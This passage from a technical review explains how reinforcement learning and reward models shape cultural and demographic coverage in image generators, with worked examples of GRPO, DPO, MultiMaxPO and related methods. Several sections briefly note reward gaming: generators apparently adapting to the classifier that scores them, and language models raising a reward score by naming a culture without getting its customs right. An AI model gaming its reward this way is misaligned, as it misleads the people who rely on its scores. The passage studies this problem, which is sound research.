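All three generators did best on the broadest question. Scores on different questions are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is consistent with images that look plausible for a country but depict the object incorrectly. General improvements in image quality helped little. Public comparisons of overall quality imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time, yet its rating for the first question is only 0.26 higher.

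One of the artefacts is *banku*, a type of dumpling from Ghana. A generator drew a bank when given only the name, a man when "Ghana" was added, and food only when "dumpling" was added as well. Automatic measures tended to overrate this picture of food, but a Ghanaian participant saw a generic dumpling that did not reflect Ghanaian cooking. A classifier with a label for dumplings, or even for African food, might well accept the picture.

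Automatic measures are not yet good enough to supply the missing detail. Rege and colleagues used SigLIP 2, from the same family of encoders that *Debias Anything* uses for steering, to score how well pictures matched sentences naming the country. The scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of whether the picture could be found in their country, at 0.07 to 0.20 depending on the generator. The best measure Rege and colleagues tested reached a correlation of 0.28.

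Quality also varies within a country, so a single score per country would hide differences between categories. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* introduces CultDiff, a benchmark of landmarks, clothing and food from ten countries, with 50 artefacts per category for each country. Three people from each country compared pictures from three generators with real photographs. Among pictures from FLUX.1 [dev], South Korea's ranked second of the ten countries in similarity to the photographs for architecture, but ninth for food. Ethiopia's ranked fifth for architecture and last for both clothing and food.

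The same people rated how well each picture matched its description. On a scale from 1 to 5, FLUX's lowest averages in the three categories were 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing. The United States and the United Kingdom had the highest averages in all three. However, the study found no statistically significant difference between the countries it classed as overrepresented and underrepresented, and its researchers attribute this to the small sample. South Korea, with the lowest food score, belongs to the overrepresented group. The rankings are therefore better evidence of uneven quality than of a consistent gap between rich and poor countries.

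*Exposing Blindspots* tested what happens when a generator edits a picture to fit a country better. It covered six countries, five families of models and 36 subjects, from houses to soldiers. In one experiment, the models received the same kind of instruction five times in a row, for example to make the picture represent traditional clothing in Korea. Reviewers from each country rated the original and later versions for image quality and cultural representation. Their combined ratings fell sharply for most models and countries, while the match with the prompt, as measured by CLIP, stayed level or rose slightly.

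In another experiment, two models converted whole scenes into the style of another country. They often added flags or changed the colours while leaving clothes, buildings and signs wrong or unchanged. Scenes for countries other than the United States often turned into drawings or paintings, while American ones remained photographic. These cues could be enough for a classifier to identify the country, so a method that rewards recognisability might encourage them. The study recommends explicitly penalising these shortcuts during training.

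More detailed automatic checks did better. For the repeated edits, the researchers had one model write yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia articles and another answer them from the pictures. This method chose the same best picture as the reviewers 73.8% of the time and the same worst picture 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance among four pictures. However, these checks compare versions of one picture, and their success depends on whether Wikipedia describes the custom.

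Kiden and colleagues asked people what an evaluation should look for. They also reviewed 27 studies and found that researchers most often represent culture through demographic categories such as nationality, ethnicity or skin tone. Fewer studies used food, clothing, festivals or religious practices, and only a few combined all of these. Demographic labels are also the easiest to give an adversary or a classifier, although they describe the least about how people live.

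The team worked with 59 people from 19 countries, partly through three online workshops, and then tried out the resulting method with evaluators from eight countries. A central conclusion of the workshops was that members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. The method combines numerical scores with open questions about what is wrong with a picture and what harm that might do. The evaluators disagreed within communities as well as between them, so even a separate label for every region or custom would not always give developers one correct picture to aim for.

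## Reinforcement learning: scoring single outputs and scoring sets

Supervised fine-tuning needs good examples, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score for each finished picture the generator makes. The score can come from a classifier, a fixed rule or a reward model, which predicts people's judgments and can make cultural errors of its own. These scores work for properties of a single picture, such as sharpness or a correctly drawn *hanbok*. Coverage is a property of a set of pictures, so it needs a different kind of score.

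### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The score comes only after the last denoising step, but training has to change what the network does at every step. Researchers therefore treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. Each decision is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner picture, given the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The generator is the policy, the rule that gives each possible decision a probability. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the finished picture.

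Each step must involve some chance so that its decision has a probability. The program therefore draws the next picture from a bell curve centred on the network's proposal. Suppose the network proposes 0.50 for one number in the picture and the program draws 0.60. Training then moves the proposal towards 0.60 if the finished picture scores well, and away from 0.60 if it scores badly. Every step gets the same credit, even if it had little to do with the result, so the method needs many pictures for these errors in credit to average out.

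Many recent generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, are flow models. They follow a fixed path from noise to picture, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the path so that the overall mix of pictures stays the same at every noise level. In its experiments, training was much less efficient with less randomness. Language models don't need this change because they already sample each token.

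### GRPO, the KL penalty and DPO

Some prompts are harder than others, so a score means little by itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each picture with others made for the same prompt:

A = (R − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

R is the picture's score and A is its advantage. If four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes the last picture more likely and the first one less likely.

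*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) names two mechanisms that keep this process stable. One is clipping, which limits the effect of a single lucky batch. A good picture adds no further credit to a decision once the ratio of that decision's new probability to its old one exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number.

The other mechanism is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which keeps the model close to the pretrained one. Training maximises

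average reward − β × KL, where KL = average of ln(π / π₀).

π is the probability that the model being trained gives an output, π₀ is the probability under the pretrained model, and the average is over outputs from the model being trained. Suppose the pretrained model draws 90% of its weddings in one style and 10% in another, and training makes the two equally common. KL is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. With β = 0.05, the change outweighs the penalty only if it raises the average reward by more than about 0.026. The penalty discourages garbled pictures, which the pretrained model rarely makes, but it also favours the original 90:10 imbalance.

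Developers of current image generators use this method to improve general quality. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, combines a reward model for visual appeal with another for how well the picture matches the prompt.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the formula for the policy that balances reward and KL penalty perfectly:

π* = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the reward and Z is a number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses this formula in reverse. It implies that r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z, so a model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Z is the same for every output for a prompt and cancels out when the method compares two of them. If people preferred output w to output l, the loss is

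−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5.

DPO therefore trains on pairs of outputs that someone has already compared, without a reward model or new outputs. If annotators only choose the better wedding picture in each pair, the data don't show how varied a set of wedding pictures should be.

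### Two forerunners from 2024

Two research teams had already tried to reward sets of images. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 for a more even mix of skin tones. They wrote no prompts by hand. A captioning program described 240 million pictures of people from Pinterest, and the researchers removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. For each prompt, the generator made 16 pictures, and a classifier sorted them into four skin tones. The measure of imbalance was

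√Σ(p − ¼)²,

where p is the share of each skin tone, and the reward was this number with a minus sign. Four pictures of each tone give 0, while 16 of the same tone give 0.87.

On portraits of people in 100 occupations, training lowered the imbalance from 0.556 to 0.453. If the other three skin tones are equally common, the most common tone's share fell from about 73% to 64%. A simpler method that fine-tunes the generator on its own best-scoring pictures reached 0.464. The effect was probably modest partly because all 16 pictures in a batch shared one reward. In a batch with 15 light-skinned dentists and one dark-skinned dentist, every picture got the same reward, although only the picture of the dark-skinned dentist made the batch more varied.

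Zhang and colleagues also found that training on one reward can worsen results on another. Training only on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, worsened the imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659, averaged over several test sets. Training only on skin tone lowered the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. When they trained on both rewards and a third for drawing the requested objects, the imbalance fell to 0.499 and the ImageReward score rose to 0.701.

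In *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Miao, Wang and colleagues replaced the classifier with about 50 reference pictures, for example 25 faces with glasses and 25 without. In one version, their Diversity Reward rises when the generated pictures resemble the references and falls when the generated pictures resemble each other. To give each picture its own reward rather than one shared by the whole set, they subtract the score of the set without that picture from the score of the full set. A picture that adds something new therefore gets a higher reward than a near-copy.

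They tested the method on Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a headshot of a person" and measured the KL distance from an even split. For glasses, it fell from 0.375 to 0.0006 or less, a change from about 90:10 to almost 50:50. For young and older people, it fell from 0.578 to 0.0002 or less. These results are much closer to the target than those for skin tone, but the task was much easier because it involved one prompt and one two-way attribute at a time. In a separate test with an ImageNet generator, five generated pictures were enough to calculate a useful reward, but two or three were too few. At least 30 reference pictures worked well, while five did not.

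Reference pictures could work better than labels for representing culture, because pictures of real weddings show customs that nobody has labelled. However, the reward depends on how an image encoder measures similarity between pictures. Miao and colleagues used CLIP as the encoder, and it may miss the difference between dresses from two regions.

### Why scoring each picture separately doesn't produce coverage

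A mode is one of the groups or variants that a set of pictures should include. If a generator draws each mode d with probability q_d, and pictures of that mode score r_d, the average reward is

Σ q_d r_d.

When outputs are scored one at a time and one mode scores slightly higher than the others, the generator gets the highest average score by producing only that mode. If all modes score the same, a 99:1 mix gets the same average score as an even one, so the reward does not favor the even mix. Adding a bonus for the rare mode only changes which mode dominates.

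Onoda and colleagues observed equal scores in practice. They scored each picture for two perceived genders with a classifier whose two probabilities always add up to 1. After standardisation, the two advantages cancelled out for every picture. Single-image GRPO therefore had no training signal, and its LoRA weights never changed.

The score of a picture has to depend on the other pictures in the group. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, do this by counting. In their method, Fair-GRPO, a classifier sorts N pictures for one prompt by gender, age and race. A picture in a category with n members gets

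ln((N − n)/n) − average of this quantity over all the categories.

With 12 men and 4 women, each picture of a man scores −1.10 and each picture of a woman scores 1.10. With eight of each, all the scores are zero. The method limits each score to between −5 and 5 and then adds the scores for the three attributes.

Chen and colleagues trained LoRA weights for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 neutral prompts. They measured balance by entropy, where 1 means that all categories have equal shares and 0 means that all outputs fall into one category. The first column of the table shows balance on neutral prompts. The second shows balance on prompts with nine loaded words, such as "aggressive" and "professional", and is close to the result for the worst word. The third is the square root of the product of the first two.

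| Version | Neutral prompts | Loaded prompts | Combined | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.732 | 0.371 | 0.521 | 5.79 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on labelled faces | 0.755 | 0.472 | 0.597 | 5.34 |
| Fair-GRPO | 0.822 | 0.558 | 0.677 | 5.76 |

Fair-GRPO improved balance more than supervised fine-tuning did and reduced visual quality much less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the combined score rose from 0.655 to 0.788. The paper reports a combined score of 0.619 for supervised fine-tuning, which does not match the score's two components.

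Chen and colleagues see no sign that the model learned to exploit the reward, because the combined score rose with the reward during training. But the same classifiers produced both numbers, so a picture misclassified in the model's favor would have raised both. The classifiers identified all three attributes correctly in about 90% of a sample of generated pictures.

### The set objective of MultiMaxPO

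Onoda and colleagues published a different solution, MultiMaxPO, in July 2026. It scores a set of k pictures by how many of the listed modes appear in it. As in the earlier calculation of coverage, mode d appears at least once among k independent pictures with probability 1 − (1 − q_d)^k. The average number of modes in the set is therefore

Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k].

For two modes, the formula gives:

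| Set size k | Shares of 90% and 10% | Shares of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.94 |

With k = 1, every mix scores 1, so scoring pictures separately doesn't favor an even mix. With k = 2, the uneven mix scores 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, and the even mix scores 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. The slope of each term is k(1 − q_d)^(k−1). At k = 2, that is 1.8 for the rare mode and 0.2 for the common one, so moving probability to the rare mode raises the total. For any k above 1, this gain disappears only when the shares are equal, which is the only mix with the highest total.

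Classifiers give probabilities instead of certain labels, so the method takes the highest score in the set for each mode and adds these up. Suppose one picture scores 0.9 for Korea and 0.1 for India, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. Their total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, while two copies of the first picture would total only 1.0. If the method instead added up each picture's scores first and then took the maximum, every set would score 1.

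In the simplest version, a picture's credit for a mode is how far its score for that mode exceeds the next best picture's. In the varied pair, the first picture gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for Korea and the second gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for India. The two copies get nothing. In practice, the generator makes 16 pictures per prompt, and the program averages the credit over many smaller sets drawn from them. It also subtracts a baseline, so a picture that repeats a mode can get negative credit. These credits replace the advantages in GRPO, and the rest of training stays the same.

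The modes don't have to be groups of people. In one test, the researchers rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for seven colour ranges, which a fixed rule measured from the pixels. They took the best score for each colour among 12 pictures, and the average of these scores rose from 0.236 to 0.370, compared with 0.227 for single-image GRPO.

### Results for perceived race

In the main experiments, Onoda and colleagues used five categories of perceived race: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. They trained on 1,080 prompts such as "a photo of the face of a person", with added details of style and setting, and tested on 200 occupations with 16 pictures each. CLIP scored the pictures during training. For independent checks, they used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and FairFace, a face classifier. The table gives the Fairness Score, which is 1 when all groups have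 equal shares. The counting reward is the researchers' own version of Fair-GRPO.

| Version | SD 3.5, CLIP | SD 3.5, Qwen2.5-VL | SD 3.5, FairFace | FLUX.1-dev, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.387 |
| Single-image GRPO | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Counting reward | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.474 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.581 |

MultiMaxPO did best on both generators according to all three classifiers. On FLUX.1-dev, its score also rose from 0.331 to 0.473 with CLIP and from 0.117 to 0.287 with Qwen2.5-VL. The smaller gains there may be due to shorter training, since each update used an eighth as many pictures.

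Picture quality did not decline. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore, which predicts human preferences, rose from 0.784 to 0.793, and prompt match stayed about the same. Weak Guidance, a method that steers the generator without training, came close in fairness, with a FairFace score of 0.738, but its PickScore fell to 0.733 and its prompt match fell from 0.222 to 0.156.

According to FairFace, the share of White people fell from 57% to 27%, while the share of Black people rose only from 3% to 8%. The labels are uncertain. CLIP labelled 212 of 500 real White faces as Latino, and all three classifiers agreed on only 14 to 26% of the generated pictures that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. The Fairness Score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695 when counting only the pictures on which all three agreed, so these disagreements don't explain the improvement.

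Coverage for individual prompts improved much less than the pooled shares. All five categories appeared among the 16 pictures for 9% of prompts before training and 19% after. A generator that produced the five categories equally often for every prompt would reach 86%, and one that gave every occupation the same uneven mix as the pooled results after training would reach about 65%. Much of the balance in the pooled shares must therefore come from combining occupations that are skewed towards different groups. The counting reward reached 17% and single-image GRPO 16%, so MultiMaxPO's advantage is small on the measure closest to its own objective.

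The benefit also depended on the prompt's wording. Training raised the FairFace score by 0.28 when the test prompts began with "a photo of the face of", as the training prompts did. When the test prompts began with "a professional headshot of", the score rose only from 0.332 to 0.448. Two other wordings gave similar gains of about 0.11.

FLUX.1-dev had a related problem with perceived gender. The pretrained model generated 91% women on a sample of the neutral training prompts, but 65% men on the occupations. Training on the neutral prompts made it generate more men, which did not help balance the occupations. After training on other occupations instead, its Fairness Score for gender rose from 0.705 to 0.795. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was already close to balanced for gender, and training lowered its FairFace score slightly, from 0.823 to 0.808.

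The benefit of larger sets also had a limit. Increasing the set size k from 1 to 5 raised the FairFace score from 0.517 to 0.773. From 5 to 13, the CLIP score continued to rise, from 0.664 to 0.703, but the FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL scores showed no further gain. Beyond five pictures, the generator was probably adapting to the classifier that scored it.

### Why counting did worse

Onoda and colleagues suggest that the counting reward produced weaker results because it discards partial evidence, such as a 30% probability that a person looks Indian, and gives no credit to a category with no pictures.

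The formula has another weakness when several categories are missing. In one batch from the pretrained FLUX.1-dev, FairFace labelled 12 bookkeepers White and four Latino. The researchers' version adds 0.000001 to avoid dividing by zero, so each of the three missing categories contributes about 16.6 to the average, which comes to 10.0. The White pictures score −11.1 and the Latino ones −8.9, and the lower limit raises both to −5. Because all 16 pictures then have the same score, the batch gives GRPO no training signal, although it is one of those that most need correcting.

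None of these explanations is complete. The researchers also tried a version that adds up probabilities instead of counting labels. This keeps partial evidence and should largely avoid the problem with zeros. It scored 0.557 on FairFace, compared with 0.578 for ordinary counting in the same test. The comparison comes from the team behind the rival method, and no shared test includes Chen and colleagues' original model.

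### Diversity collapse and two remedies

When developers use RL to improve quality alone, the generator often starts producing nearly identical pictures. The formula for the best policy explains why. Suppose that two kinds of wedding are equally common at first and score 0.90 and 0.80. With β = 0.05, their probabilities under the best policy differ by a factor of e², so the first kind makes up 88% of the output. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, and the second kind almost disappears. A reward model that scores white wedding dresses slightly higher than red ones could therefore remove red ones from the output.

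Liu and colleagues add that the KL penalty acts only on pictures the model still produces. Once red dresses are very rare, they hardly appear in the training batches, so the penalty can do little to bring them back. A stronger penalty would preserve more variety but also prevent the model from learning much.

Their method, DRIFT, gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group. To stop strange or broken pictures from earning large bonuses, it sets an upper limit. It calculates separate advantages for quality and variety and adds them with a weight λ:

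A = A_quality + λ A_variety

It also adds noise to the encoded prompt during training and leaves out pictures that are unlike the rest of the batch, because their extreme scores can speed up the collapse. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, the results were:

| Version | Reward | Variety (DreamSim) | Variety (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
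| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

DRIFT did better than GRPO on both reward and variety, but it still lost most of the original variety. Recall is a fairer measure of variety than DreamSim, a model of visual similarity, because DRIFT uses DreamSim during training.

Liu and colleagues' further claim that the bonus leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged is doubtful. The bonus, added up over all the denoising steps, equals the variety score of the finished picture. A slightly worse but more unusual picture can therefore earn a higher total, and this trade-off makes the method useful.

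Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each picture's reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

R′ = R / ρ, with ρ = Σ exp(−distance² / 2h²)

The sum runs over all the pictures in the group, including the picture itself, and h sets how close two pictures must be to count as neighbours. Suppose three pictures are nearly identical, a fourth is very different, and all four score 0.9. The first three have a ρ of about 3, so their rewards fall to about 0.3 each, while the fourth has a ρ of about 1, so its reward stays at about 0.9. Ordinary GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero. With the scaled rewards, the advantages are −0.58 for each of the similar pictures and 1.73 for the different one.

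In theory, this makes each kind of output appear in proportion to its reward. A kind with probability p appears in proportion to p, but the method scales its reward by 1/p, so the two effects cancel and leave only the original reward. Two equally broad kinds that score 0.9 and 0.8 would have shares of 53% and 47%. However, the method also keeps worse outputs. If a correct ceremony scores 0.9 and a garbled one 0.3, the garbled one still appears in a quarter of the pictures.

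The researchers first tested this on a navigation task with four equally good destinations. With GRPO, every run went to the same destination, while with scaled rewards each destination received between 23.6% and 25.8% of the runs. They then trained a small language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they left unchanged. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of clearly different pictures in a group. When the reward covered both visual appeal and match with the prompt, the Vendi score rose from 8.8 with GRPO to 13.0 with scaled rewards, and the score for matching the prompt stayed at 0.24.

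With a reward for the match alone, the Vendi score rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but the match fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Shekhawat and colleagues had given full reward to any picture with a match above 0.2, so the rewritten prompts could move away from the user's request without losing reward until the match fell to that threshold.

Both methods reward visual differences without specifying which ones matter. Twelve pictures of the same ceremony with different lighting and camera angles could score high for variety while showing only one tradition.

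### Modes that someone has to list

MultiMaxPO requires someone to list in advance which differences matter. The lists used in the experiments cover colours, perceived race and perceived gender, but no cultural practices. The five racial categories also leave out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people, so training does not reward the generator for showing them.

Using the method for family meals in Iran would require separate modes for eating at a table and around a *sofreh*, and a scorer that can tell them apart. The pretrained model would also have to draw a *sofreh* occasionally, because the method can only make outputs the model already produces more common. Rewarding the highest score for each mode could lead to exaggerated images if the most stereotypical *sofreh* scores highest. The objective does not encourage variety within a mode.

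Onoda and colleagues set k to the number of modes, and their method requires more than k pictures per prompt, so longer lists need more pictures. A list of 80 regions would require at least 81 pictures for every training prompt, compared with 16 in their experiments.

The objective can target an unequal distribution by giving each mode a weight, but the weights are not the target shares. For two modes to have optimal shares of 75% and 25%, their weights must be in a ratio of 3 to 1 at k = 2 and 81 to 1 at k = 5. The researchers tried unequal weights only in a synthetic experiment, without an image generator.

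## Reward models and their cultural errors

The results of reinforcement learning can be no better than the score. Developers can inspect a fixed rule, such as the one that measured colours in the tests of MultiMaxPO. A reward model is harder to inspect because it is a neural network that learned to score outputs from examples of people's choices.

### From human comparisons to a training signal

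To collect the examples, developers show people two or more outputs for the same prompt and record which they like better. The reward model gives each output x a score r(x). Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

probability that people prefer w to l = σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss and turns any number into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice people made. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a priest blessing herbs in a German country church. The reward model scored the preferred picture 1.22 and the other, which showed no church, 0.51. The difference of 0.71 corresponds to a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.40.

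Suppose that people who have never seen an Indian wedding compare a bride in red with a bride in white, and 60% choose white. The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the white dress higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that does this fits its data perfectly, so the error comes from who answered and what they were asked.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind three widely used image scorers. PickScore's data came from anonymous users of a web app, who typed in prompts and chose the picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated pictures for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them by overall quality. For HPS (Human Preference Score), annotators ranked pictures from ten generators, putting image quality ahead of prompt match. None of these tasks involved judging whether a picture was right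 for a particular country.

GRPO then discards the size of the error. If four wedding pictures differ only in the dress, and the two red ones score 0.50 and the two white ones 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 for red and 1 for white. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. In practice, the pictures also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect in any one group. Those other differences average out over thousands of groups, but a consistent preference for white dresses doesn't.

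### How well image scorers agree with people

For *Culture in Action*, Malakouti and colleagues asked people from 11 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a picture showed an activity in their own country. Two people rated each picture, giving 796 sets of ratings. The table shows the rank correlation between automatic scores and these ratings.

| Scorer | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
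| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| Measure from *CuRe* | 0.10 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, asked the same question as the people | 0.10 |
| FAITH, using Qwen2.5-VL | 0.42 |
| InternVL3, asked the same question | 0.20 |
| FAITH, using InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked the same question | 0.48 |
| Another person | 0.58 |

The first four scorers measure how well a picture matches a text or how much people would probably like it. For a prompt naming the "elephant ant man game", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors, CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare the picture with the prompt, rates pictures containing real elephants more highly. More exaggerated pictures generally got higher scores of this kind, but people rated them as less faithful. On pictures from Qwen-Image, the correlations with people's faithfulness ratings were −0.28 for CLIPScore and −0.24 for ImageReward,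 so choosing the highest-scoring pictures would have tended to select the less faithful ones.

FAITH does much better with the same underlying models because they only have to list what is in the picture, and the program does the scoring. GPT-4o did just as well when simply asked for a rating, so the list mainly helps to get good results from weaker models and to show what is wrong with a picture.

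Training on FAITH scores could still produce sparse scenes containing little beyond what the descriptions mention, because the metric counts unmatched elements as hallucinations. By this count, about half of the elements were hallucinated even in pictures from the best generators. Malakouti and colleagues did not train a model on the score. They used the lists of errors to write editing instructions for another image model, and the four examples they show improved.

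These correlations also mix different countries and activities, whereas GRPO compares only pictures for the same prompt. A scorer that rates every Nigerian picture low would look poor in the table but could still rank those pictures correctly against each other. Chang and Chen's test is closer to how GRPO uses a scorer, because it compares pairs of pictures for the same prompt. The pairs came from CulturalFrames, a benchmark in which people from ten countries judged generated pictures. VQAScore chose the picture people preferred in 76.8% of pairs, GPT-4o in 72.5%, PickScore in 68.0% and CLIPScore in 52.6%, which is barely above chance.

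So some general scorers are more useful within a prompt than the table suggests. But Chang and Chen had removed the pairs with similar human ratings, which are the hardest to rank. Noticing some of the remaining errors, such as the missing church, also takes little cultural knowledge.

### Whom the image scorers favour

Abdel Magid and colleagues found consistent biases in the scorers, which can push training in a particular direction. Random errors could also cause low agreement, but they would only slow training. The researchers used ReNO, which raises a picture's score by adjusting the starting noise step by step and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", for example, they began with noise that produced an Asian woman and then used ReNO to raise the picture's score.

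If the score measured only quality, raising it should not have changed the doctor into a different person. Of the pictures that initially showed people who were not White, 89.2% were classified as showing White people afterwards with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures of White people almost always stayed White. When the researchers lowered the score instead, people of other races mostly kept their appearance.

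PickScore had a different bias. Optimising for it raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, although the prompts described ordinary scenes such as a person holding a phone.

The researchers then scored existing sets of pictures in which people differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the text was a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender more common in that job in the United States. The effect was weaker when uniforms and workplaces were visible, perhaps because these were better evidence of the occupation than the person's gender was.

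The study also used CLIP to classify people's race, which is a weakness because CLIP is one of the scorers and the basis of HPS. The optimisation may have changed CLIP's classifications more than it changed how the people in the pictures look to viewers. ReNO changes single pictures and doesn't train the generator. However, the 2024 experiment with Pinterest captions did train a generator, and using ImageReward alone made the mix of skin tones less even. Neither study measured food, dress or customs, but a scorer that favours typical pictures of doctors may well favour typical pictures of weddings too.

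### A cultural scorer for images

Chang and Chen built their reward model to account for details that prompts leave out, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Its inputs are the picture, the prompt and a fixed instruction to consider family roles, greetings, etiquette, religion and festive dates. The underlying model, Phi-3.5-vision, has 4.2 billion weights. In such models, small details can fade as information passes through the layers, so the final layer also uses an early representation of the picture before the score is calculated.

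The researchers trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 70% of 3,323 CulturalFrames pairs and reserved about 15% for the final test. It chose the preferred picture in 83.5% of the test pairs. Without the step that looks back at the early representation, accuracy was 81.1%. With only about 500 test pairs, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points, so that step may contribute little. Accuracy fell to 74.7% without the fixed instruction, but the researchers removed it only after training, which probably exaggerates its importance.

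The model scores a picture in 0.21 seconds, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore, which matters when training needs millions of scores. Chang and Chen used it only to rank finished pictures, not to train a generator, so nobody yet knows whether training with it would improve the pictures or whether a generator would learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Writing criteria before judging

For text, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested existing reward models in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, in ten languages. For each question, a reward model must pick the only appropriate answer out of four. The researchers made the wrong answers by giving language models reference material about a different culture. The best reward model was right 76.5% of the time, and questions about values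 were the hardest.

The researchers also changed answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to see what affected the scores. With the better reward models, changing the cultural fact had the largest effect. With the weaker ones, deleting the culture's name, translating the answer or rephrasing it had a larger effect. A language model trained with a weaker reward model could therefore raise its score more by mentioning "Chinese culture" than by getting the custom right.

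Their remedy, Think-as-Locals, is a language model that receives a question and two answers, writes criteria for judging the answers in the relevant culture, and then chooses one. They trained it with GRPO using two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The second measures how much the written criteria raise the log probability of the correct choice. If they raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47.

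On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.6% to 78.8%, while a model more than thirty times its size scored 76.0%. Most of the gain may come from the training data. When the researchers retrained a rival reasoning method on comparable data, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, about three points below theirs.

Think-as-Locals was used only to judge answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 17 other reward models, one at a time, to test whether CARB scores predict the results. The scores explained more than 60% of the variation in performance on cultural tasks, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual benchmark. It is therefore reasonable to expect that Think-as-Locals would be a good training reward, but this has not been tested.

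### Checking statements one by one

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CulFiT*, avoid a learned overall score. A language model splits an answer and a reference answer into short statements, called knowledge units, and matches them. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's statements that match the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's statements that the answer covers. The score is

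F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If four of an answer's five statements match the reference and cover half of it, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. The method also checks whether the answer identifies the right cultural group, topic and language.

Feng and colleagues used the score to train language models. They first fine-tuned on about 45,000 questions, each with a critique of the model's original answer. A little under half of the questions were in languages other than English. They then applied DPO to 16,334 pairs in which the model's answer had scored below 0.7. Including pairs with higher-scoring answers made the results worse, probably because the two answers in a pair were then too similar to learn from.

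For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 on the team's own test rose from 64.5 to 72.9. That test uses the same measure as the training, so the rise from 66.5% to 73.1% on CulturalBench, a separate multiple-choice test, is better evidence. On everyday questions from 16 countries and regions, the model improved for all but South Korea, but its score for Ethiopia was still only 12.3%. The scored pairs accounted for a small part of these gains, since without them F1 was 70.8 and accuracy on CulturalBench was 71.9%.

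The statements make errors easy to find, but the score can be no better than the reference. If the reference describes Iranian families eating only around a *sofreh*, a true statement about eating at a table lowers precision as much as a false one would. Language models wrote the references in CulFiT from existing collections of cultural facts, so gaps in those collections affect the training signal.

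### Rewarding norms that nobody mentions

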